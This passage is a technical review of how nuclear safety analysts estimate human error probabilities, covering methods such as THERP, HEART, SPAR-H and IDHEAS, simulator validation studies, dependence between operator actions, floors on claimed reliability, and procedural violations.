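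The Energy Institute's *Guidance on quantified human reliability analysis (QHRA)* (2012) works through an example in which a tube bursts in a process plant's propane condenser. An operator has to isolate the condenser by closing four valves by hand. Closing the water valves before the propane valves lets pressure build up and can rupture the condenser. The analyst takes a probability of 0.01 from a table for omitting a step when a procedure exists but nobody uses it, and multiplies it by 5 for stress, which gives 0.05. The other ways to fail all involve a propane valve that sticks, and together they add about 0.0005. Tubes burst about once every three years, so the analyst expects a rupture about once every 60 years.

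Almost all of that result comes from one line of one table. The Energy Institute deliberately put flaws in the example, and several concern what the tables leave out. The valves have no labels, which probably makes a mix-up more likely, but the analyst adjusted only for stress. The tree also omits the case where an operator knows that a propane valve has stuck and closes the water valves anyway. THERP has no explicit value for such a decision, which may be why the analyst left it out.

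THERP's developers set the table values by judgement. NEA understands that they drew largely on watching people assemble nuclear weapons and work in industries other than nuclear power. There is statistical evidence that the method is reasonably good at predicting errors in carrying out actions. It is much less useful for assessing how a crew works out what is happening.

### General tasks and error-producing conditions

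HEART, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, which Jerry Williams developed in Britain in the 1980s, avoids the small steps. The analyst matches the whole task to one of a few general types, each with a nominal error probability. The analyst then picks the conditions that make error more likely from a list. Each has a maximum effect, the most it could multiply the probability by, and the analyst judges what proportion of that effect applies:

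HEP = nominal probability × product of [(effect − 1) × assessed proportion + 1]

Suppose an analyst treats feed and bleed as changing the state of a system by following a procedure, with some checking. HEART gives this type of task an error probability of 0.003. The analyst also identifies two conditions that make error more likely. Shortage of time to detect and correct errors has a maximum effect of 11, and the analyst assesses the proportion of that effect at 0.2. Unfamiliarity with a rare but important situation has a maximum effect of 17, with an assessed proportion of 0.1.

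Shortage of time: (11 − 1) × 0.2 + 1 = 3

Unfamiliarity: (17 − 1) × 0.1 + 1 = 2.6

HEP = 0.003 × 3 × 2.6 = 0.0234, or about 0.023

The crew would fail about once in 43 attempts. The next table keeps everything else the same and changes only the proportion for unfamiliarity.

| Proportion for unfamiliarity | Multiplier | HEP |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.009 |
| 0.1 | 2.6 | 0.023 |
| 0.3 | 5.8 | 0.052 |
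| 0.5 | 9 | 0.081 |
| 1 | 17 | 0.153 |

An analyst who thinks that crews train for this often enough might choose 0.1, and a colleague who has watched them hesitate might choose 0.5. The colleague's result would be about three and a half times the analyst's, and the formula doesn't show which is right. The choice of general task matters even more. HEART gives 0.16 for a complex task that needs a high level of comprehension and skill, which is arguably a fair description of deciding to open the reactor circuit. With the original two conditions, the formula then gives 1.25. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the analyst would have to treat failure as certain.

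EDF's British nuclear business uses a version of HEART called NARA (Nuclear Action Reliability Assessment), which keeps this kind of calculation but has task types meant for nuclear plants. *The Assurance of Human Computer Interfaces and Interactions* (2020), a study for ONR by the engineering consultancy Frazer Nash, calls it somewhat ironic that NARA puts more emphasis on interfaces than HEART does and less on the psychology of the task.

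### Separating diagnosis from action

American regulators often use SPAR-H, which splits a task into diagnosis and action. *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* (Whaley, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) defines diagnosis broadly enough to include even a simple decision to act. The nominal error probability is 0.01 for diagnosis and 0.001 for action. The analyst multiplies each by values for eight performance shaping factors: available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, interface design, fitness for duty, and work processes. The overall human error probability is roughly the sum of the two results.

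Several bad conditions can push a result above 1, as in HEART, but SPAR-H has a correction for this:

HEP = (nominal × combined multiplier) / (nominal × (combined multiplier − 1) + 1)

If the multipliers for diagnosis come to 250, simple multiplication gives 2.5 and the correction reduces it to about 0.72.

Whaley and colleagues warn against counting one problem twice. A complicated task takes longer, for example, so an analyst could penalise it for both complexity and lack of time. They recommend counting only the main difficulty, unless each would cause trouble without the other. They also tell analysts to leave a factor at its nominal value when there is too little information to judge it. As a result, an analyst who knows nothing about the crew's training gets the same number as one who has checked that it is adequate.

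### Curves and distributions of time

After Three Mile Island, analysts needed a way to represent failures of diagnosis, and as a stopgap they used curves that relate the chance of failure to the time available. The nominal curve in the 1983 edition of THERP gives a 0.1 chance that a crew has not diagnosed an event after 10 minutes, 0.01 after 20 minutes and 0.001 after 30. Within this range, a licensee that shows its crew has ten more minutes can claim one-tenth the chance of failed diagnosis without changing any instruments or procedures.

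The Office for Nuclear Regulation is wary of these curves and prefers another method, or at least independent support for the result. The curves also don't account for confident mistakes, which extra time may not correct. Enhanced Bayesian THERP, a Scandinavian variant, partly addresses this by adjusting the curve for procedures, training, feedback from the plant, mental load and the need for coordination.

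The NRC's newer family of methods, IDHEAS (the Integrated Human Event Analysis System), treats time separately. Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)*, describe the data behind it. The analyst considers how the crew could fail at detecting a problem, understanding it, deciding, acting, or coordinating with other teams, and these failures together have a probability Pc. The chance that a crew doing everything correctly still runs out of time is Pt. Then:

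HEP = 1 − (1 − Pc) × (1 − Pt)

Suppose the crew needs 20 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 5 minutes, and has 30 minutes available. If the times follow a normal distribution, about 2.3 per cent of crews will be too slow, so Pt is about 0.023. With a Pc of 0.01, the HEP is about 0.033. Giving the crew another hour would reduce Pt almost to zero, but the HEP would stay near 0.01 because of Pc. Including Pc seems a better way to treat a grace period than relying only on the tiny probability in the tail of the time distribution.

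### Tests with real crews

The International HRA Empirical Study compared analysts' predictions with what crews did in a simulator at Halden in Norway. Fourteen crews of licensed operators handled an easier and a harder version of a steam generator tube rupture, and crews also handled a loss of feedwater. Teams of analysts used 13 methods between them and made their predictions without seeing the results.

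In the easier version, one crew out of 14 failed to identify and isolate the damaged steam generator in the time allowed. In the harder one, a broken steam line hid the usual signs of radiation, and seven crews failed. The required action was much the same in both, so the difference in failures was mostly due to the conditions.

The methods generally gave higher error probabilities to the harder actions. But their estimates for the same action often differed by a factor of ten or more, and some were far too low for the most difficult actions. Most methods had only one team applying them, so it was hard to tell whether a poor prediction came from the method or from the team.

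Its American successor was designed to separate the two. Four crews ran three scenarios on a US plant's training simulator, and nine teams of analysts made predictions using four methods, with at least two teams on each method. Teams using the same method still disagreed, sometimes by a factor of ten, largely because they understood the task and its difficulties differently. According to a later comparison that Frazer Nash cites, both studies found SPAR-H relatively optimistic.

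These studies could test rankings better than absolute values. If all 14 crews succeed at a task, the true chance of failure could still be as high as 19 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. With four crews it could be 53 per cent. Predictions of 0.1 and 0.001 would both be consistent with 14 successes. Showing that an HEP is below 0.001 would take about 3,000 trials without a failure.

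NEA calls the two studies only an initial step towards validation. Its group of specialists compared a dozen methods and found that almost none had been thoroughly tested for whether analysts get consistent results. It rated most of them low on this because the evidence was missing, not because it had concluded they were unreliable. The Office for Nuclear Regulation expects a second analyst to arrive at a similar human error probability. Given the American results, a licensee should probably have a second team redo the task analysis from the beginning, since checking the arithmetic would miss most of the disagreement.

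### Digital control rooms

THERP's tables describe switches, dials and indicator lamps. In a modern control room, operators also have to find the right screen among many, and they can lose track of what a display is showing or which equipment they have selected. During the UK's assessment of the AP1000 and EPR reactor designs in 2010, reviewers compared the older methods with published error rates for computer interfaces. THERP, its simplified version, ASEP, and SPAR-H all gave error probabilities that were about ten times too low.

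In 2020, Frazer Nash collected 67 error rates for tasks on computer interfaces, 53 of them from the nuclear industry, and grouped most of them by theme.

| Theme | Typical HEP (geometric mean) | 5th to 95th centile |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity, including diagnosis | 0.07 | 0.003 to 0.9 |
| Limited time | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.5 |
| Teamwork and communication | 0.005 | 0.002 to 0.01 |
| Following procedures | 0.01 | 0.003 to 0.1 |
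| Moving between screens | 0.02 | 0.008 to 0.05 |
| Reading data | 0.01 | 0.002 to 0.05 |
| Operating controls | 0.01 | 0.004 to 0.04 |
| All data | 0.02 | 0.002 to 0.4 |

Frazer Nash concludes that there is no general case for claiming a human error probability below 0.001 on a computer interface. For tasks that involve diagnosis, it suggests a range from 0.1 to 1, or from 0.01 to 1 if practical trials have shown that the interface helps people think. For simple actions, it suggests 0.001 to 0.1. A licensee with good data on its own interface could claim a lower probability.

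The consultancy strongly warns against using the figures directly as human error probabilities (HEPs), with good reason. The figures combine data from licensed operators and students, on tasks ranging from handling reactor faults to clicking on icons. Some of the experiments on limited time gave people as little as 80 per cent of the time the task normally took, so high error rates were to be expected. Very low error rates may be missing only because the experiments were too small to detect them.

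It is also not clear that screens are the cause. At Halden, Massaiu and Fernandes put 36 questions about the state of a plant to 16 licensed American operators, who answered them once from conventional panels and once from digital displays. The operators were about 20 per cent slower with the digital displays, but the difference in errors was not statistically significant. The kind of question, such as comparing two values or working out whether a whole system was lined up correctly, mattered more than the type of display. The test left out moving between screens, where a digital interface might be expected to do worst.

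The study also includes mixed evidence on digital control rooms. In Liu and Li's survey, 69 operators consistently rated digital control rooms as more complex to work in than conventional ones. But Wu and colleagues found that people made about a tenth as many false diagnoses when a screen grouped information by what the plant needed to do, rather than showing a diagram of pipes and pumps. The older methods' main weakness may be how they treat operators' thinking, a problem that digital control rooms make harder to ignore.

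### Data from simulators

Operators train in simulators regularly, so recording their errors could eventually supply the thousands of trials that a single experiment cannot. The NRC's database, SACADA (Scenario Authoring, Characterization, and Debriefing Application), collects results from this training. Korean researchers have a similar scheme, HuREX (Human Reliability data Extraction). In early work they observed experienced operators in simulators of two reactor types and published 22 provisional error probabilities for tasks such as gathering information and carrying out instructions.

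The Korean team compared some of its data with existing methods. Most of the values were within a factor of ten of those in CREAM, an older method that concentrates on how people think. Two values from the standard Korean method were within a factor of four of the team's. Frazer Nash notes that the early data do not seem to include errors in moving between screens. The databases also classify errors differently, which makes them hard to pool.

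For IDHEAS-DATA, Xing and colleagues reviewed a wider range of evidence, including plant records, simulator studies, experiments and data from other industries, and sorted the results into 27 tables. Twenty cover individual influences on performance, such as noise, fatigue and unfamiliar scenarios. The others cover topics such as the lowest error rates on record, the combined effect of several influences, and how long tasks take. The NRC wanted the evidence compiled because many conventional methods lack a strong basis in data, and the resulting uncertainty is sometimes large enough to affect its decisions.

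A broad collection like this gives an analyst some evidence on almost any condition, but much of it comes from tasks other than running a reactor. For example, a laboratory test may show how much interruptions increase typing errors, but someone still has to judge whether interruptions would have the same effect on a supervisor reading an emergency procedure. The Office for Nuclear Regulation asks for that judgement in writing whenever a licensee takes a human error probability from a database.

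### Judgement and comparison

These methods are therefore open to the criticism that their numbers are really expert judgement. THERP's tables came from its developers' judgement, and HEART depends on the analyst's choice of proportions. ATHEANA supplies no data and instead has a formal process for asking experts. Even IDHEAS-DATA includes expert estimates. Frazer Nash cites research showing that analysts' ratings of performance shaping factors can differ from the actual conditions. It adds that critics within the field blame some of the disagreement on undue optimism or a desire to get the right answer. That should worry an inspector, because a licensee usually knows which HEP it needs to meet its risk target.

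The charge is largely correct, but judgement can still be useful for comparisons. Swain and Guttmann thought their probabilities good enough to compare different arrangements of equipment, procedures and practices within a plant, and for "gross comparisons among plants". HEART's arithmetic shows why this can work. If extra simulator sessions halved the proportion for unfamiliarity from 0.1 to 0.05, the HEP would fall from 0.023 to 0.016, or by about 31 per cent. If the nominal value of 0.003 is ten times too low, both HEPs are too low by the same factor, so the percentage reduction is unchanged.

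This works only when the estimates for both options have the same error. It fails if the method ignores whatever differs between them. In the condenser analysis, labelling the valves would have left the HEP at 0.05, and a manager might have concluded that labels were a waste of money. Comparing a person with a machine, as probabilistic analysis routinely does, is also unsafe. An operator with an HEP of 0.002 looks more reliable than an automatic system with a failure probability of 0.005, but if the HEP is ten times too low, the operator is four times as likely to fail.

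A single HEP therefore seems reasonable for comparing two versions of the same task, as long as the method can represent the difference between them. A range is safer for comparing an operator action with equipment or with a risk target. For computer interfaces, Frazer Nash recommends running the risk model with both the best and the worst plausible values. If the plant meets its target only at the favourable end of the range, the licensee needs better evidence from its own crews or a design that depends less on them.

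The Energy Institute argues that the main value of estimating error probabilities often comes from understanding the task. In its condenser example, the analyst identified the most dangerous error, closing the water valves first, before looking up any probabilities. The manager could then have fitted a pressure relief system or put a warning sign beside the valves without waiting for an estimate.

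## Dependence between actions and floors on claimed reliability

Each estimate so far has covered a single action, but a crew often has several chances to stop a fault from doing harm. After losing all feedwater, operators might start the standby pumps by hand, then try to restart a main pump, and finally turn to feed and bleed. The core is in danger only if they fail at all three. Suppose an analyst gives each failure a probability of 0.001. Multiplying the three gives a one-in-a-billion chance that all fail, which would make the crew far more reliable than the pumps.

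The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent, meaning that failing at one action makes failure at the next no more likely. But a crew that thinks it has lost only one pump might fail at all three actions for that one reason. The analyst therefore needs conditional probabilities:

P(all fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails if the first has failed) × P(third fails if both have failed)

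Analysts have known this since WASH-1400, the first American reactor safety study. According to Hamza's doctoral thesis, *Causal Framework for Modeling Dependencies of Human Failure Events*, the study warned that assuming independence could produce unrealistically small probabilities. Hamza thinks methods for modelling dependence have improved only slowly since THERP.

### How failures become linked

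Direct dependence means that failing at one action makes failure at a later one more likely. An operator may carry a wrong idea from one task to the next, or a colleague may accept the first operator's misreading of the plant. A failed action can also use up time that the next one needs. The Office for Nuclear Regulation expects licensees to look for these links between different responses to a fault, between a response and an earlier maintenance error, and between repairing equipment and then testing it.

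Many analysts model dependence only between responses to the same accident. *Dependencies in HRA* (He, Andersson and colleagues, 2016) surveyed 16 nuclear organisations around the world for a Nordic project. Fifteen modelled this kind of dependence, but only one modelled dependence between errors made before a fault and the response to it. Most of these organisations' models would have missed such a link at Three Mile Island, where feedwater valves left closed before the accident added to the confusion of the crew that throttled the injection.

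Indirect dependence arises when a shared condition, such as heavy workload or a poor safety culture, makes several failures more likely even though none of them causes another. *Use of Minimum Bounds for Joint Human Error Probabilities in PRA* (Presley, Parry and colleagues, 2016) cites a review of 35 events at nuclear plants. Most involved 6 to 12 failures that mattered little individually. The most common were weak command and control, inadequate maintenance and procedures, and known problems that nobody had corrected. An analyst who compares actions two at a time will find few dependencies of this kind.

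People can also depend too much on automation. Suppose an automatic valve fails to open once in 1,000 demands, and an alert operator would overlook the failure once in 100 times. Multiplying gives one undetected failure in 100,000 demands. But if years of reliable operation have made the operator's check a formality, and the operator now overlooks half of the failures, the figure is one in 2,000, fifty times higher. A formula that starts from an earlier human failure cannot represent this, because the operator became inattentive while the valve was working. The Office for Nuclear Regulation asks licensees to identify such cases and improve the task or the equipment.

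### THERP's five levels

To judge direct dependence, analysts look for what the actions have in common. For the three feedwater actions, the main coupling factors might be:

- Crew: the same people decide on all three actions.
- Cue: all three decisions rely on the same steam generator level gauges.
- Time: the actions follow one another within minutes, so little new information arrives in between.
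- Place: the operators work at the same panels, with the same displays and distractions.
- Procedure: one procedure leads to all three actions, and a crew that picks the wrong procedure may miss them all.

He et al. compared six methods and guides and found that all of them consider crew and time but differ on the other factors. A licensee can reduce the dependence between actions by using different instruments or by giving some steps to someone else.

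The analyst then chooses one of THERP's five levels of dependence. In the formulas, N is the probability of failing at the second action if it is independent of the first.

| Level | Probability of failing at the second action after failing at the first | If N is 0.001 | If N is 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| Low | (1 + 19N) / 20 | 0.051 | 0.050 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N) / 7 | 0.144 | 0.143 |
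| High | (1 + N) / 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The formula for low dependence amounts to assuming that the second failure follows automatically in one case out of twenty and has its usual probability in the other nineteen. The second failure follows automatically in one case out of seven for moderate dependence and one out of two for high dependence.

When N is small, the result depends almost entirely on the level of dependence. Training that made the second action ten times more reliable would lower the figure for low dependence only from 0.051 to 0.050, while removing the dependence would lower it to 0.001. A licensee that wants a reliable sequence of actions should therefore usually work on separating them before improving each one.

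The next table applies the levels to the three feedwater actions. Analysts write one in 100,000 as 1E-5 and one in a million as 1E-6. The last column shows the effect of a floor of 1E-5, the lowest probability an analyst may claim.

| Dependence of the second and third actions | Calculation | Result | With a floor of 1E-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero, zero | 0.001 × 0.001 × 0.001 | 1E-9 | 1E-5 |
| Low, low | 0.001 × 0.051 × 0.051 | 2.6E-6 | 1E-5 |
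| Moderate, high | 0.001 × 0.144 × 0.50 | 7.2E-5 | 7.2E-5 |
| Complete, complete | 0.001 × 1 × 1 | 1E-3 | 1E-3 |

Moderate dependence might suit the attempt to restart the main pump, and high dependence might suit feed and bleed if the crew is absorbed in the restart by then. With those levels, the joint failure probability is about 72,000 times higher than if the actions were independent. If both actions are assigned low dependence instead, the joint probability falls below the floor, and applying the floor raises it about fourfold.

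### Choosing the level

These results are only as reliable as the choice of dependence level. EPRI's *Establishing Minimum Acceptable Values for Probabilities of Human Failure Events* (2010), a report from the American electricity industry's research institute, includes a decision tree that many US analysts use. It assigns one of the five levels based on whether the same crew performs both actions, whether the actions share cues, how close together they are in time and place, whether there are enough people, and how stressful the situation is. EPRI describes the basis of THERP's rules as obscure, and objects that analysts apply the same conditional probability whether the crew misunderstood the fault or slipped in carrying out a step. A misunderstanding seems much more likely to make the next action fail too.

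THERP's developers also meant the levels for small steps within a task, such as pressing one button after another. Whaley and colleagues argue that whole actions are different, and that two of them are dependent only if a single mistaken mindset persists through both. Anything that corrects the mindset removes the dependence. They therefore tell analysts to treat dependence as the exception and to justify it when they find it. Traditional American practice is instead to assume that actions in the same accident are dependent until an analyst shows otherwise.

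A simulator experiment gives some support to Whaley and colleagues. In the loss-of-feedwater trials at Halden, some crews failed to start feed and bleed before the steam generators boiled dry, but all of those crews started it before the core was damaged. According to He and colleagues, most of the analysts who had used THERP's dependence levels to predict the later outcome were too pessimistic. The crews had more time by then, and level readings that stayed flat gave them a new clue that the gauges were faulty. They also had less to do, because there was no longer any point in trying to feed the steam generators with the other pumps.

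Analysts would not typically include this scenario in a PSA, He and colleagues caution. At Three Mile Island, the crew kept its mistaken diagnosis despite many contrary signs. Whether actions can be treated as independent depends on whether something happens between them that would make the crew think again. Among the grounds that He and colleagues accept for assuming independence are a successful action in between, a long interval, distinct cues and a different crew. For a safety case, it seems better to assume dependence until the licensee can identify one of these, because wrongly assuming independence can make the result thousands of times too low.

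### What a floor stands for

Even a careful analysis of dependence can produce a very small failure probability. Some analysts then apply a human performance limiting value, which replaces any lower calculated probability. EPRI describes this value as a placeholder for causes of failure that nobody has thought of or that the method leaves out.

Whaley and colleagues illustrate the idea with heart attacks, which kill about one in a million men aged 40 to 50 every hour. That risk hardly matters if the operator's human error probability is 0.001. But if an analyst calculates that the operator will fail once in a million attempts, a heart attack is as likely as all the other causes of failure combined, and many other unlikely events start to matter too. The example works better for a lone operator than for a crew, where a colleague could take over.

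The Office for Nuclear Regulation also uses the floor to represent indirect dependence. The licensee should first analyse direct dependence and calculate the conditional probabilities, then apply the floor. An analyst who skipped the first step and entered 1E-5 for the three feedwater actions would claim a failure probability seven times too low in the case with moderate and high dependence.

### How low the floors go

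EPRI credits the guidance for NARA, the British method based on HEART, with introducing human performance limiting values. According to He and colleagues, the British values are 1E-4 for a single operator and 1E-5 for a team. An analyst can use values as low as 1E-6 or 1E-7 if the crew has a very long time, such as more than 12 hours, and the licensee justifies the favourable conditions.

The best-known American figure comes from the NRC's guide to good practice in human reliability analysis, NUREG-1792 (2005). It suggests that the combined probability of all the human failures in one accident sequence should not fall below about 1E-5, because it is hard to rule out rare shared causes such as a heart attack. The people who wrote it told Whaley and colleagues that they had wanted to make sure analysts considered dependence and had not intended a hard limit, but many analysts have treated the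 figure as one.

MERMOS, a French method, uses addition instead:

HEP = sum of the probabilities of all identified ways to fail + residual

The residual is between 1E-4 and 1E-5. If the identified ways to fail have a total probability of 2E-5, adding a residual of 1E-4 gives an HEP of 1.2E-4, whereas a floor of 1E-4 would give 1E-4. Adding the residual seems more logical, since unknown causes exist alongside the known ones, but the difference is small.

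The values differ in what they cover as well as in size.

| Source | What it covers | Value |
|---|---|---|
| British limiting values | A single operator | 1E-4 |
| British limiting values | A team | 1E-5, or 1E-6 to 1E-7 with a very long time available |
| SPAR-H | One action | 1E-5 |
| MERMOS | One action | Residual of 1E-4 to 1E-5, added to the rest |
| NUREG-1792 | All human failures in a sequence | About 1E-5, unless the analyst justifies less |
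| Swiss regulator | All responses in a sequence | 1E-5, or 1E-6 with help from the emergency response team |
| Office for Nuclear Regulation | One action or several combined | Closer scrutiny below 1E-5 |

The Office for Nuclear Regulation's guide does not set a minimum. When a licensee claims less than 1E-5, inspectors may check that it has chosen equipment over people where it could, examined dependence across the whole sequence, and considered reasonable ways to reduce the risk.

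American utilities had no common practice when EPRI surveyed them informally for its 2010 report. EPRI received seven responses from six companies. Three described no floor for combinations of actions, although one of these companies reviewed very low values and tested the effect of any below 1E-8. The other four used floors between 1E-5 and 5E-7, often with a lower value for longer accidents. One plant applied a floor of 1E-5 to a failure to start feed and bleed combined with a failure to refill a fuel tank several hours later.

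Floors for single actions rarely made a difference. One company used a floor of 1E-5 and had to raise only 3 of the 253 probabilities it reported for four plants. The usual American methods seldom produce such low values for one action. Combinations of actions are more of a problem, because multiplying even ordinary values soon gives a tiny result.

### Objections and replies

EPRI concedes that no objective evidence supports any of these floors, which all reflect their developers' judgement. Presley and colleagues add that 1E-5 and 1E-6 are convenient partly because they match thresholds that regulators already use for decisions. This is a fair criticism of any particular number but a weaker argument against having a floor, because omitting the floor amounts to giving unknown causes a probability of zero, which has even less support.

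Floors can also distort the ranking of risks. A sequence that gives the crew two or three chances to recover may get the same probability as one that gives it five, and managers who plan training from the ranking could then choose badly. At plants with a lot of backup equipment, EPRI expects the floors to be among the largest contributors to the calculated risk. In the NRC's system for grading inspection findings, a floor of 1E-5 has raised some findings from very low risk to "white", the next grade up.

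Part of the distortion comes from double counting. Presley and colleagues describe two accident combinations that each involve three human failures and share two of them. With a floor of 1E-5 on each combination, the model gives a total of 2E-5. But if the floor stands for a single cause, such as a crew member's heart attack, that one event would produce both combinations, and the total should be 1E-5. An analyst can avoid this by modeling the unknown cause as a single event that defeats every action concerned, instead of giving each combination its own floor.

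EPRI proposed graded floors to deal with the unequal cases. For combinations of actions, it suggested 1E-5 for low dependence and 1E-6 for very low dependence. These levels differ mainly in whether an alarm alerts the crew that the second action is needed. If the actions are fully independent, the analyst would use the calculated value with no floor. The three feedwater actions could not qualify as independent, because EPRI requires independent actions to serve different safety functions and to have a success between them. Still, removing the floor based on a judgement of independence seems risky, because a wrong judgement would have the largest effect when there is no floor.

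Another complaint is that a floor does not show what to improve. A plant manager cannot remove an unknown cause. The Office for Nuclear Regulation partly addresses this by prescribing that the analysis of direct dependence come first, which can lead to practical changes such as a separate alarm. Once a sequence has reached its floor, more training or another manual backup will not lower the claimed risk, so the designer has to achieve any further reduction through equipment.

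Presley and colleagues also argue for floors. The software that solves a risk model discards combinations below a cutoff, so a dangerous sequence can drop out of the results if an analyst wrongly assumed that the actions were independent. A floor keeps the sequence in the results, where reviewers can see it. Methods of assessing dependence vary so much in quality that a reviewer may have little confidence in a very low value.

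As a compromise, they recommend leaving the floor out of the main model and running a second calculation with a minimum of 1E-5 or 1E-6. If the plant still meets its criteria, the analyst records the result and stops. If it doesn't, the analyst finds the sequences responsible and explains for each how procedures, alarms and fresh staff would keep one mistake from leading to others. This preserves the ranking and gives reviewers something specific to examine. It would be less reassuring if the analyst could always write a persuasive explanation, so a reviewer would need to see cases where the exercise led to a change at the plant.

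### Work since 2020

The newer American methods try to replace general levels of dependence with specific causes. *Integrated Human Event Analysis System Dependency Analysis Guidance (IDHEAS-DEP)* (Kichline, Xing and Chang, 2021) sets out the NRC's version. The analyst first checks whether two actions share functions or systems, location, personnel or procedures, or happen close together in time. If so, the analyst works out how failing at the first action would change the conditions for the second, then recalculates the probability of failing at the second under those conditions.

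Kichline and colleagues distinguish three ways the conditions can change. The first failure may leave the crew with less time or more tasks, the crew may carry over the same misunderstanding, or the two actions may compete for staff, tools, water or electricity. For feed and bleed, an analyst might find that the attempt to restart a pump had used up ten minutes and occupied the only free operator. Such a finding explains the increase in failure probability, which a THERP level alone does not. The method accounts for the harm from an earlier failure but gives no credit for an earlier success. In November 2025 the NRC invited public comments on the method until 26 January 2026 (*Research Information Letter Report*, 2025).

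The older approach can generate tens of thousands of combinations of human failures that the analyst has to assess. *Completion of EPRI Credible Dependent Failure Mechanisms (CDFM) Methodology* (Thornsbury, Julius and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to reduce that number. The analyst groups actions that a single credible mistake could defeat, describes that mistake in a short narrative, and adds it to the model as one event. The analyst then gives failure of the whole group its own probability, much as engineers do for a shared cause that disables several pumps.

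In their example, seven actions protect the seals of the pumps that circulate water through the reactor. The crew has 10 to 30 minutes for each. The analysts considered shared causes such as misleading instruments and skipped steps in a procedure, and judged them all negligible or inapplicable. The remaining possibility was that the crew might concentrate on the wrong problem. The method assigns this a probability of 5E-4 if less than an hour is available, and 5E-5 if there is more time for outside help to arrive. An alternative calculation, which takes the lowest probability of failed diagnosis among the seven actions, gave 1.4E-4.

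Thornsbury and colleagues derived the figure of 5E-4 from the 1E-5 that EPRI had proposed as a floor in 2010. They raised it to 5E-5 because of the uncertainty, then multiplied by ten for the shorter time. The number that decides the example is therefore still a judgement, although it is now tied to a named cause that a plant can address through training. That cause has some basis in experience, as the researchers mention an event at the H.B. Robinson plant in which the crew overlooked seal cooling while dealing with a fire.

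The method also keeps a floor by having analysts add an event for "unanalyzed dependencies" to almost every response in the model, which should avoid the double counting that Presley and colleagues described. According to Thornsbury and colleagues, the 2024 edition of the American standard for probabilistic analysis requires analysts to define a value for such a floor. In April 2026, independent reviewers found no fundamental flaws in the method but wanted better documentation of the technical basis for grouping the actions. American specialists seem to be settling on a floor that is visible in the model and separate from the dependence they can explain. They have not agreed on its value, and no one has enough data to choose between 1E-5 and 1E-6.

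## Violations and departures from procedure

A floor on the claimed failure probability allows for causes that nobody has thought of. People sometimes decide not to follow the procedure, and analysts usually leave this well-known cause of failure out of the calculation too.

The Office for Nuclear Regulation defines a violation as a deliberate but not malicious departure from a rule, procedure or standard. Suppose a technician has to check four valves. If she loses count and checks only three, she makes an error. If she skips the fourth because it is hard to reach, she commits a violation. If she leaves it closed to damage the reactor, that is sabotage, which the site's security arrangements have to prevent. People who commit violations normally expect no harm, and they may not know what the rule is for.

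Some departures are justified because the procedure does not fit the situation. If the instruction is to start a pump that is standing in floodwater, the crew should find another way to deliver the water. Licensees can handle many such cases through waivers and temporary instructions, which the Office for Nuclear Regulation expects them to assess as administrative controls. The regulator also accepts that a worker with both hands in a glovebox cannot hold a written procedure, so a colleague might read out each step.

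The hard cases are those with no time to get approval. The operator then has to judge whether departing from the rule is safer than following it, which requires knowing what the rule protects against.

### Routine, situational and exceptional violations

Human factors specialists commonly sort violations by how they arise. A routine violation is one that has become the normal way of working. At Sellafield's Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant (THORP), which recovered uranium and plutonium from used fuel, staff got into the habit of requesting instrument repairs verbally, without going through management. Livens and Bodel point out in *Towards a simpler and safer nuclear sector* that this left no written record to show a manager that an instrument kept failing.

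A situational violation happens because the conditions of the job make the rule hard to follow. THORP operators had to keep a small depth of acid in a sump, a pit that collects leaks, so that its level gauge would work. Topping up the acid was difficult, so they often left the gauge in alarm. According to Human Factors 101's *THORP (Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant)*, supervisors condoned this, so the situational violation became routine.

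Exceptional violations are rare, and people tend to commit them when something unusual has gone wrong. In December 2013, managers at HALES, a Sellafield plant that handles highly radioactive liquid, broke well-known rules on controlling radiation, apparently while trying to fix equipment. They spread contamination and caused an over-exposure to radiation. ONR's *HAST 9 Investigation Report* (2014) describes them as experienced and well respected, and records that they could give no rational explanation for their actions. Two employees received formal cautions on 1 May 2014, according to the information request published in ONR's *Sellafield* (2025).

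Telling the last two types apart takes evidence about the circumstances. ONR considered whether a heavy workload, unclear priorities or missing drawings had put the managers under pressure, and found nothing to establish that they had. If it had, the violation would have looked situational, and the case for changing the job would have been stronger.

### What the probability leaves out

Most methods for estimating human error probabilities assume that people are trying to do the task as the procedure describes. The result is the chance that they try and fail. A fuller calculation would add the chance that they do not try:

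P(failure) = (1 − v) × HEP + v × F

Here v is the probability that people depart from the procedure, and F is the probability of failure when they do. Suppose a technician who checks a valve properly has a 0.001 chance of missing that it is closed. If technicians sign the sheet without looking one time in 20, they will miss every closed valve on those occasions, so F is 1:

P(failure) = 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.051

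The check is about 51 times less reliable than the HEP suggests. Clearer labels might halve the HEP, but the total would hardly change.

A second check may not help much either. An analyst who treats two proper checks as independent would multiply 0.001 by 0.001 and claim one failure in a million. But if shifts that skip one check also skip the other, and this happens one time in 20, the real figure is about one in 20. This is indirect dependence, and a limiting value of 1E-5 would be far too low to cover it.

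Some methods address part of the problem. THERP has a value for omitting a step when nobody uses the written procedure, but it covers forgetting the step, not choosing to skip it. Jerry Williams later proposed adding to HEART's error-producing conditions a list of violation-producing conditions, including inconvenience and a low chance of detection. An analyst could have recognised both at THORP, where topping up the sump was awkward and nobody kept a formal log of standing alarms.

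The conditions are useful as prompts, but they are harder to turn into a probability. Analysts would need to know how often people ordinarily break a rule, and interviews and simulator trials are unlikely to reveal that.

The alternative is to analyse violations in words. The Office for Nuclear Regulation expects licensees analysing a task to look for reasonably foreseeable violations as well as errors. For each one, they should work out the consequences and what would reveal or correct it. Where the consequences could be serious, they should also consider violations during recovery that might make the fault worse. The regulator's advice on calculating probabilities mentions violations only where a licensee claims that someone would recover from them, so in effect a licensee can leave v out of the sum but still has to deal with the violation.

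UK court judgments on sections 2 and 3 of the Health and Safety at Work Act, which protect employees and the public, support this approach. The Office for Nuclear Regulation explains that the judgments in effect require employers "to think deliberately about things which are not obvious". Regulation 3(1) of the Management of Health and Safety at Work Regulations 1999, which requires a suitable and sufficient risk assessment, also supports the approach. A licensee therefore cannot dismiss a violation just because a trained person seems unlikely to commit it.

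### Tokaimura, 1999

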